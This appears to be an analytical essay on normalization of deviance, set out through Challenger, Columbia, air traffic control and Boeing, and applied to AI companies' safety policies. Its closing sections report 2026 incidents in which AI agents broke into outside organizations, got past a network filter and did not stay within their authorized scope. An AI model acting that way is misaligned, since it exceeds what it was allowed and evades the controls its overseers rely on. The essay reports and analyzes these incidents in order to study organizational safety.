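If drift was rare at NASA, it would be a striking coincidence that it had affected the part that failed on Challenger. If half the hazards had drifted, there would be an even chance of that by coincidence alone. Columbia adds evidence, because engineers had also come to accept foam strikes. But Vaughan contributed to the investigation of that accident, so its investigators already knew about the pattern. The share of hazards that drifted is unknown. If the gradual acceptance of anomalies is part of all change, as Vaughan writes, the share may be high, as in the table's lower rows, which would weaken her argument.

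NASA loosened at least one other shuttle standard without a disaster. Feynman described how it relaxed its rule on cracked turbine blades in the main engines, and no shuttle was lost to a broken blade. This doesn't prove the new rule was safe, since a hazard with a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the shuttle on each flight would probably not have destroyed one in 135 missions. A proper comparison would have to count near misses as well as losses.

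The archive makes that comparison difficult. The Commission asked NASA for every document on the solid rocket boosters and later deposited them in the National Archives. Vaughan writes that her research would not have been possible without the accident. The accident therefore determined her evidence as well as her choice of case. She obtained some material on other parts, but nobody compiled a comparable file on a part that had worked.

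Organizations also look less closely at a problem when nothing goes wrong. Atlantis lost a piece of foam during its launch the year before the Columbia accident, and NASA investigated very little, according to an article in strategy+business. The research behind the article covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries, so successes and failures can be studied together. But researchers can't learn from launch counts how each organization treated its anomalies, and a sociologist studying that question would have found much less to read about Atlantis than about Columbia.

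### Was the danger visible in the temperature data?

Thiokol's engineers made the same kind of selection mistake the night before the launch. They compared the temperatures of flights with O-ring damage and left out those without it.

Seven flights had damage in the joints between motor segments, the type that failed on Challenger. Their joint temperatures were 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75 °F, which doesn't look like much of a pattern. The other 16 flights with recovered boosters were all at 66 °F or warmer. With those included, all four of the coldest flights had damage, compared with 3 of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

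35 / 8,855 ≈ 0.4%

The University of Waterloo teaching sheet *Challenger*, by Cherry, uses the case to show what can happen when people assess a trend from only part of the data. It draws on *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), in which the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley asked what the earlier flights could have predicted. They fitted a curve for the chance *p* of damage in any one of the six joints at temperature *t*:

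log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 5.085 − 0.1156*t*

| Joint temperature | Chance of damage in each joint | Expected number of damaged joints out of six |
|---|---|---|
| 70 °F | 5% | 0.3 |
| 53 °F | 26% | 1.6 |
| 31 °F | 82% | 4.9 |

A damaged joint could still hold, so they also had to estimate how often damage to the first ring would cause the second to fail. They concluded that a launch at 31 °F had at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic joint failure, and that waiting for 60 °F would have cut this to about 2%.

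In a 1991 reply, *Problems in Extrapolation Illustrated with Space Shuttle O-Ring Data*, Michael Lavine objected that the coldest flight in the data was at 53 °F. The estimate for 31 °F therefore depends on a part of the curve that nobody could check. A curve that follows the one above down to 53 °F and then goes flat would fit every flight equally well, but it would predict a 26% chance of damage per joint at 31 °F instead of 82%. There were physical reasons to expect colder rubber to do worse, but nobody could tell from the flight data how much worse.

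Lavine's objection is right about the 13%, but it weakens the case for postponing the launch much less. The engineers only needed to know that cold flights had a worse record than warm ones and that this flight would be 22 degrees colder than any before it. Both facts were available, and Thiokol's recommendation not to launch below 53 °F followed from them without an estimate for 31 °F.

Thiokol's engineers had raised the cold as a danger before the launch, so the statisticians weren't picking temperature from a long list because of the accident. Picking from a list would have made a chance pattern more likely, since the engineers also suspected many other factors, including the putty and the pressure of the leak check. An analyst who tried 20 unrelated factors would have about an 8% chance of finding at least one with a pattern as strong as the 0.4% one.

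Taken at face value, the 13% estimate also left up to an 87% chance of getting through launch without a catastrophic joint failure. Had that happened, the decision to launch would have been just as bad, but the teleconference would probably have become one more case in which engineers worried about the O-rings and the shuttle came home.

### Rival readings of the same record

People who agree on the facts of Challenger still disagree about what kind of event it was. The Commission saw a failure of management, Feynman compared the launches to Russian roulette, and Vaughan thinks people conformed to rules and beliefs they shared.

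Charles Perrow, the sociologist who wrote *Normal Accidents*, thought Vaughan's emphasis on culture hid a case of powerful people overruling less powerful ones. On the night of the teleconference, a senior Thiokol manager told the vice president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol's managers then reversed the engineers' recommendation.

The two explanations can be hard to tell apart, even in evidence that Vaughan quotes. An engineer told investigators that he should have done everything he could to stop the launch, but added, "I'm not of that grade structure or anything". Vaughan uses this to show how engineers learn to accept hierarchy, but it is equally good evidence that the engineer had no power and knew it.

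Other evidence helps to separate the two. The engineers had recommended the earlier flights in their risk assessments, so managers don't seem to have been overruling them for years. The booster engineers who opposed launching Challenger had previously initiated a two-month launch delay, so they weren't powerless in general. Delays were also common. NASA postponed Challenger's last launch three times and the launch before it seven times, which suggests that it wasn't willing to fly regardless of the risk.

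This makes Vaughan's reading more convincing for 1981 to 1985, while Perrow has a strong case for the last night. Vaughan is probably right that everyone involved was following familiar rules, but some of them could also decide which arguments counted.

The sociologist John Downer describes a further possibility in *"737-Cabriolet"* (2011). He calls it an epistemic accident, one that happens because people relied on a false belief that they had good reasons to hold. His main example is a Boeing 737 that lost part of its roof over Hawaii in 1988, after small fatigue cracks joined up in a way that engineers did not expect, given their understanding of the aircraft. No organization can test every assumption behind a complex machine, so on this view even a careful one will have some accidents.

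Parts of the Challenger story fit Downer's idea, such as the discovery after the accident that a tighter joint could seal worse in the cold. But Thiokol had already tested cold rubber and knew of a primary ring that had never sealed. Its engineers lacked a complete explanation, but they knew enough to see that their explanation had serious problems.

These readings lead to different remedies:

| Reading | What went wrong | What it would suggest changing |
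|---|---|---|
| The Commission | Managers made a flawed decision without important information | Management and communication |
| Feynman | NASA treated safe flights as evidence that the next would be safe | Honest estimates of risk |
| Perrow | Managers overruled engineers | Who has the power to stop a launch |
| Vaughan | People followed rules and beliefs that had made the damage acceptable | The rules, and the structure that kept anyone from seeing the trend |
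| Downer's idea, applied to Challenger | Engineers relied on a reasonable but false belief about the joint | How much depends on an unproven design |

Several of these causes could operate together. NASA could have given its engineers a veto and also changed how it reviewed anomalies. But the reforms aren't interchangeable, because a veto would have done nothing in 1984, when the engineers themselves thought the shuttle was safe to fly.

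### Diagnosing an AI company from outside

The Commission could make NASA hand over its files and engineers testify. Scholars have had the results for decades and still disagree about whether the main problem was power, conformity or ignorance. Someone who diagnoses normalization of deviance at an AI company usually has only some published safety reports, a few resignation statements and perhaps a leak. That evidence may show that the company accepted a particular behavior, but it is unlikely to show whether the staff had stopped seeing the behavior as dangerous or still saw the danger and couldn't get anyone to act.

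The GPT-4o update of April 2025 has the same selection problem on a small scale. In hindsight, the unease of some expert testers looks like a clear warning that the company missed, but its strength depends on how often testers had made similar remarks about versions that turned out fine, which OpenAI's accounts don't include. Such a remark would be a strong signal if testers made it about one version in 20, whereas overruling them would be a much more ordinary decision if they made it about every other version.

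People could make the same mistake about the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Anyone who now searches OpenAI's older documents for milder misbehavior by agents will probably find some, because agents misbehave in minor ways fairly often. To show that those incidents were warnings of the break-in, they would also have to count the similar incidents that led to nothing, and show that OpenAI treated the two groups differently or loosened its standard between them.

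## Attempts to recognize the pattern before a disaster

After Challenger, investigators could arrange the O-ring files into a series of warnings. The theory of normalization of deviance would be more useful if people could recognize the pattern before an accident and act on it. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 is a natural test of whether they can do both, because two diagnoses of NASA were already in print.

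### Two warnings before Columbia

Vaughan writes in *NASA Revisited* (2006) that she predicted another accident in the last paragraph of her 1996 book, because NASA was still reproducing the social causes of the first.

She was right, but the prediction is weaker evidence for her theory than it sounds. She named no date and no part, and another loss was likely anyway. Someone who knew no sociology but accepted the working engineers' estimate of 1 loss in 100 flights would have put the chance of at least one loss in the next 100 flights at

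1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The other warning was more specific. Columbia had two unrelated failures during its July 1999 launch. A pin broke loose in a main engine and ruptured some cooling tubes. Two engine controllers also shut down, but their backups took over. The shuttle came home safely. NASA then inspected the wiring of all four shuttles, found damage in every one, and grounded the fleet for repairs. It also asked a team of NASA, contractor and military experts, led by Henry McDonald, to review the whole program.

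NASA's *Space Shuttle Independent Assessment Team* (2000) explained how people had come to trust the pins that technicians used to repair the engine's liquid-oxygen injectors. Pins had come out 19 times before without rupturing the nozzle, which had made the repair seem routine, although NASA had not test-fired the repaired engines before flight. The reviewers called this "success-engendered safety optimism" and told the program to guard against "the tendency to accept risk solely because of prior success".

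This is very close to a diagnosis of normalization of deviance, made three years before the disaster. The reviewers also found 330 waivers of the rules for critical parts on that one flight, some dating from 1988. According to a NASA briefing on the review, about 200 of the roughly 500 standard repairs for the main engines were on parts in the most critical category. A standard repair is a precedent in Vaughan's sense, because each use relies on an earlier decision that the repair was good enough.

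*Statement of Henry McDonald on appearing before the CAIB, March 6, 2003* (McDonald, 2003) says that NASA responded to the review by ending cuts to shuttle staff, quickly adding 100 inspectors at Kennedy Space Center and planning to add 800 more over two years. NASA immediately carried out many of the team's more than 120 recommendations, rejected some as ineffective, and deferred or dropped others that needed a lot of money or time. McDonald was disappointed that it hadn't done more.

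But the reviewers had not examined the external tank. They worried about whether tests would find cracks in its metal, and recommended that another independent panel examine the tank, the main engines and the boosters. They had looked at the heat shield, and praised NASA's past improvements to it as "a successful corrective action program". Less than three years later, foam from the tank broke the heat shield on Columbia's left wing.

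So the team recognized a bad habit in the organization but didn't find the hazard that would destroy a shuttle, which is understandable given that it had three months to examine a very complicated vehicle. Telling an organization that it accepts risk because of past success is useful, but it doesn't show which of several hundred accepted risks to fix first.

When NASA asked the reviewers whether the shuttle Discovery was safe to fly, they answered that, after some further wiring inspections, it would probably be less risky than other shuttles that had flown recently. They did not say how risky it was in absolute terms. Their answer was honest, but people at NASA who wanted to keep flying could easily take "less risky than the last one" to mean "safe".

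### Reforms that wore off

The shuttle flew 87 missions between its return to service in 1988 and the loss of Columbia. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) concludes that by the end of this period, several practices from before the Challenger accident "had returned to NASA", including schedule pressure, a silent safety program and too little concern about departures from expected performance.

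NASA had made real changes in between. It moved control of the shuttle program to its headquarters and created a new safety office there. The Presidential Commission had wanted that office to have direct authority over safety throughout the agency, but NASA let each center keep its own safety organization. Vaughan points out that these organizations still got their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee. She also thinks the Commission misplaced the blame, because it faulted managers and procedures but not the White House and Congress, whose budget decisions had created much of the pressure.

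That pressure came back. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the shuttle budget lost 40% of its purchasing power in about a decade. Even so, in September 2001 a senior NASA official testified that the program had reduced the shuttle's risk by more than a factor of five, and called its "record of success" a testament to the people who ran it. Columbia took off on its last flight sixteen months later. The Board's executive summary, reproduced by Spaceflight Now, lists among the causes "reliance on past success as a substitute for sound engineering practices", which the 2000 review had warned about.

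Debris had damaged the shuttle on every flight, and the tank had shed foam on most of them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board says that this long history of foam strikes did not reveal the danger, even though more strikes meant more chances to detect it.

There was one last chance to recognize the problem while Columbia was in orbit. Cameras had recorded the foam hitting the wing, and engineers asked several times for satellite photographs of the damage. Vaughan (2024), in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, reports that the mission manager dismissed the requests. Some had not gone through the required chain of command, photographs would take time and delay the next launch, and managers thought nothing could be done anyway. The engineers could see that something might be wrong without a theory of organizations, but they lacked the authority to get a photograph.

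### Why near misses can reassure

A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but did not. Experiments by the management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley suggest that near misses like the 19 loose pins don't frighten people. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they had people, including NASA staff, evaluate the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. People rated the lucky manager about as well as the successful one, and better than the one whose mission failed. In related experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who didn't.

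This finding fits the shuttle history, although the experiment's participants read a short story, while the shuttle engineers had spent years analyzing burnt seals. It also suggests an easy precaution for reviewers of an AI incident. Before deciding what to do, they could write down what would have happened without the one lucky circumstance.

### Air traffic control

Most of the evidence about normalization comes from organizations that failed. Vaughan later studied US air traffic control as a contrasting case, sitting with controllers as they worked at four facilities in New England. Like NASA, their agency was short of money and worked to a tight schedule, yet in her account it kept catching and correcting small failures.

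Vaughan gives several reasons. NASA's engineers studied a problem between flights and sent their conclusions up a hierarchy, whereas controllers have to deal with a problem while the planes are moving. Controllers work in small teams with the same training, close enough to overhear each other. A facility with no room for a plane can refuse it, and the controller trying to hand the plane over then has to hold it and will probably argue. She thinks these arguments are healthy, because nobody can settle them just by being senior. Controllers also have a union, and in the 1990s the Clinton administration gave them a legal right to take part in designing new technology.

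Her best example is the 2004 merger that moved the radar controllers for Boston and for Manchester, New Hampshire, into one new building. The control room was so big that controllers couldn't hear each other and supervisors couldn't get to the screens quickly enough. Boston's controllers learned Manchester's airspace easily, but the first two Manchester controllers who trained on Boston's failed. A group of managers, union representatives and controllers from both places treated these problems as faults in the new arrangement rather than something to get used to. They rearranged the desks, divided up the airspace differently and changed how pay matched skill.

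Organizations should probably listen to the people who do the work, but we can't tell from two cases which of their many differences mattered. For example, airplanes are standard products, while the shuttle was experimental, and controllers get feedback within minutes, many times a day. AI developers can collect a lot of feedback, as controllers do, but they have a poor understanding of what they are operating, as NASA did.

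Air traffic controllers often departed from national procedures because rules written for every facility didn't fit any particular one very well. Vaughan calls this improvisation "repair", while Barkett and colleagues call improvisation by operators at Three Mile Island "normalization". An outside observer who saw only the workarounds might not be able to tell repair from normalization.

Air traffic control has also had a disaster since Vaughan's article appeared. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board found more than 15,000 earlier occasions, over about three years, on which helicopters and airliners had come close to each other there. Even the standard example of a system that corrects itself had apparently operated despite a long series of near misses in one place, though this doesn't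 refute what Vaughan saw in New England.

### Looking for drift on purpose

A team of mostly Boeing staff has tried to find normalization of deviance before it causes accidents. *Reduction of Normalization of Deviation (NoD) Using a Socio-Technical Systems Approach* (Xu, Gardner and colleagues, 2024) describes surveys, checklists and training that Boeing has used in its factories and with airlines.

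In 2018, for example, five Boeing work teams took a training course and a survey about unsafe habits. They then used a checklist for about six weeks and took another survey. Both the habits and the related incidents had decreased. The article includes no figures for the decrease and no comparison with teams that didn't use the checklist. People who have just learned that a habit is bad may also be less willing to admit to it.

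Their work with an airline in China is more convincing, because it relied on flight recorders as well as what people said. Pilots are supposed to break off a landing and go around when the plane is coming in too fast, too high or otherwise badly lined up, but studies have found that they do so only 3–4% of the time. The team surveyed about 320 of the airline's pilots, interviewed 18 of them, and helped the airline make changes. Afterwards the recorders showed a significant increase in go-arounds, though again the article doesn't give the numbers.

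A third project tried to test the psychological part of the theory. Xu and colleagues predicted that pilots who repeatedly landed outside the proper zone without an accident would come to see less risk in it, and would then do it more. The landing records matched the predicted behavior, but nobody had measured how risky the pilots thought these landings were, so half of each hypothesis remained untested.

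This work shows that people can detect drift early if they have a fixed standard and regular measurements. A flight recorder makes it easy to count the landings that should have ended in a go-around. But in these cases people ignored a procedure, whereas NASA's engineers followed theirs.

Boeing's own history is also a reason for caution. The company developed its model of normalization around 2014 and says it shared the model with many business units and with executives, but the two 737 MAX crashes followed in 2018 and 2019. Some of the design decisions behind the crashes predate the model, and a factory checklist wouldn't have changed how regulators certified the plane. Still, knowing about normalization of deviance clearly didn't protect the company from a textbook example of it.

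### False alarms

Barkett and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Sedlar and colleagues of 33 studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. They report that the review found normalization of deviance in all five industries, and they take this as a sign that it is inherent to any organization that manages risk under competitive pressure. They don't say how many of the 33 studies examined an organization before anything had gone wrong.

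If the dynamics are that common, finding them is poor evidence that a disaster is coming. Suppose that 5% of risky programs are heading for disaster. The signs of normalization appear in 90% of those, but also in 50% of the programs that will be fine. Out of 1,000 programs, 45 of the 50 doomed ones show the signs, and so do 475 of the 950 others. The chance that a program with the signs is heading for disaster is then

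45 / (45 + 475) ≈ 8.7%

An investigator who found the signs would have raised the estimate from 5% to 8.7%, and would be wrong about 10 times for every time they were right. How common the signs are in healthy programs matters a great deal:

| Share of safe programs that show the signs | Chance of disaster for a program with the signs |
|---|---|
| 10% | 32% |
| 25% | 16% |
| 50% | 8.7% |
| 80% | 5.6% |

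These numbers are made up, and nobody seems to know the real ones. To estimate them, researchers would have to look for the signs in many programs without knowing how each one turned out.

Finding several signs is less informative when they tend to occur together. If the four mechanisms that Barkett and colleagues describe were independent, and each were as informative as the sign in the example, finding all four would raise the chance to about 36%. But a company under heavy production pressure is also more likely to lean on its past successes and to resist outside oversight. If the mechanisms always occurred together, finding all four would be no more informative than finding one.

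The absence of signs is more informative. In the example, a program with no signs has only about a 1% chance of disaster. So a test that is bad at identifying dangerous organizations might still be fairly good at clearing safe ones, provided that the organization can't hide the signs.

The standard of proof should also depend on what action the diagnosis would justify. An 8.7% chance of disaster wouldn't persuade many people to shut down a program for good, since that would stop more than ten safe programs for each dangerous one. But it would easily justify three months of work by an independent team, which is roughly what NASA paid for in 1999.

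### Learning or normalization?

Barkett and colleagues accept that the full record needed to prove normalization exists only after the failure, and they describe the process as "invisible to those undergoing it". The second claim is too strong, because the 2000 review found NASA's misplaced comfort after only a near miss. But the reviewers came from outside the shuttle program and could look at anything they wanted, whereas no outsider has that access to an AI company.

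Outsiders can read the companies' safety policies and their revisions. Barkett and colleagues propose using these to distinguish a company that is learning from one that is normalizing danger. If it is learning, they expect its revisions to follow new safety information and its capability thresholds to become stronger or more qualified. If it is normalizing danger, they expect the revisions to follow competitive events, the language to become more permissive, and clauses that let the company adjust to its competitors to become more entrenched.

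The proposal's great merit is that someone could carry it out. The policies are public and dated, so two people could check each other's work. Trying it on a few revisions shows where it gets difficult.

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which replaced the 2023 version in April 2025, allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This kind of clause should count as normalization, but OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

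In February 2026, Anthropic completely rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy for version 3.0. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. On the proposed test, this is the clearest sign of normalization in either company's policies. The learning interpretation also has some support, because the new policy added regular risk reports, which give outsiders more to check. If Anthropic also found that its old rule was unworkable, it was right to change it.

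**OpenAI, August 2026.** Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes a revision clearly prompted by a safety issue. If the new rules are stricter, the revision will be a good example of learning.

The February revision of Anthropic's policy, the one people argue about most, fits both interpretations, partly because of how the test is worded. A threshold that becomes more "qualified" counts as learning, but a qualification can easily make a threshold weaker.

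The timing of revisions is also hard to interpret because competitive events are so frequent. If rivals release an important model every two weeks on average, at random, about 88% of dates will have at least one release in the month before, so almost any revision would appear to follow a competitive event. Very few major revisions are available to study, either. If each were equally likely to follow a safety event or a competitive one, four out of four would follow a competitive event about 6% of the time by chance.

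A more basic problem is that the test leaves out a third possibility, the "amoral calculator" model, in which people knowingly trade safety for some other benefit. Barkett and colleagues contrast this model with normalization elsewhere in their article. A company that publicly gives up a pledge because its competitors haven't made one knows what it is doing. It may be right that pausing alone would give the lead to someone less careful, or it may be making excuses. Either way, the decision is deliberate, so it isn't normalization of deviance.

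People looking for drift may need to check documents that few others read, such as the notes explaining why a test result was acceptable for a particular release. Drift is more likely there than in public policies, because lawyers, journalists and rival companies go over each new version of a policy and rarely miss a loosened rule. NASA loosened its O-ring standard in flight reviews and tracking entries, while its published safety policy hardly changed.

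The test could be improved. One group of readers could judge whether each changed clause is looser or stricter, without knowing the date or the company. Another group could list the safety and competitive events without seeing the policies. Companies could help even more by writing down in advance what evidence would justify loosening a rule, so that anyone could check whether that evidence existed.

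### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI companies did something that NASA's booster managers never did about the O-rings before Challenger. They stopped.

On 18 August, about a month after tracing the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that OpenAI kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models had also broken into real organizations during tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, reports that the company had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

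OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. A few days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope.

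There is a fairly strong case that OpenAI had not normalized this behavior. Vaughan's five steps end with a launch, but OpenAI canceled one because of its own tests, before the model had reached the public. A company that had fully normalized the behavior would have written that some out-of-scope actions were expected and within past experience, and that the release could go ahead.

Still, most of the pauses came late. Anthropic's break-ins went back to April, but it didn't disclose them until the end of July. OpenAI acted only after its agents had attacked another company. Correcting a problem late is much better than not correcting it, but it doesn't show that either company would have reacted to milder signs.

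NASA also stopped when a problem was dramatic enough. It grounded the shuttle for 32 months after Challenger and again in 1999 because of the wiring. Vaughan notes that it always halted flights to fix a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine. NASA kept flying with the O-ring and foam problems because they were ambiguous and the shuttle seemed to tolerate them. We would therefore expect even an organization that normalizes smaller problems to pause after a break-in that made headlines. To tell whether OpenAI and Anthropic normalize smaller problems, we would need to know what they did about the minor incidents that nobody outside the companies heard about.

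NASA's reaction to O-ring damage became milder as the damage recurred, because each case looked more familiar than the last. OpenAI reacted more broadly the second time its agents got around their restrictions, less than a month after the big training run resumed. Normalization predicts the opposite, but these are only two data points, and the second incident shows that whatever OpenAI had fixed in August wasn't enough.

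OpenAI also said that it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead, whereas on the night before Challenger's launch it fell on those who wanted to wait. Barkett and colleagues recommend the same rule for every stage of a release, and they would give the power to stop to people who aren't responsible for the schedule. In September both companies also promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. NASA's experience with its new safety office suggests checking what authority those evaluators get.

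The pauses themselves could set a good or bad precedent. GPT-6.1 Astra failed because it didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope. Its successor will probably do better but still not be perfect. Shelving GPT-6.1 will have made the company safer if reviewers hold the successor to the standard that GPT-6.1 failed. If they instead judge it by whether it improves on GPT-6.1, they will be using a model that was too dangerous to release as their baseline.
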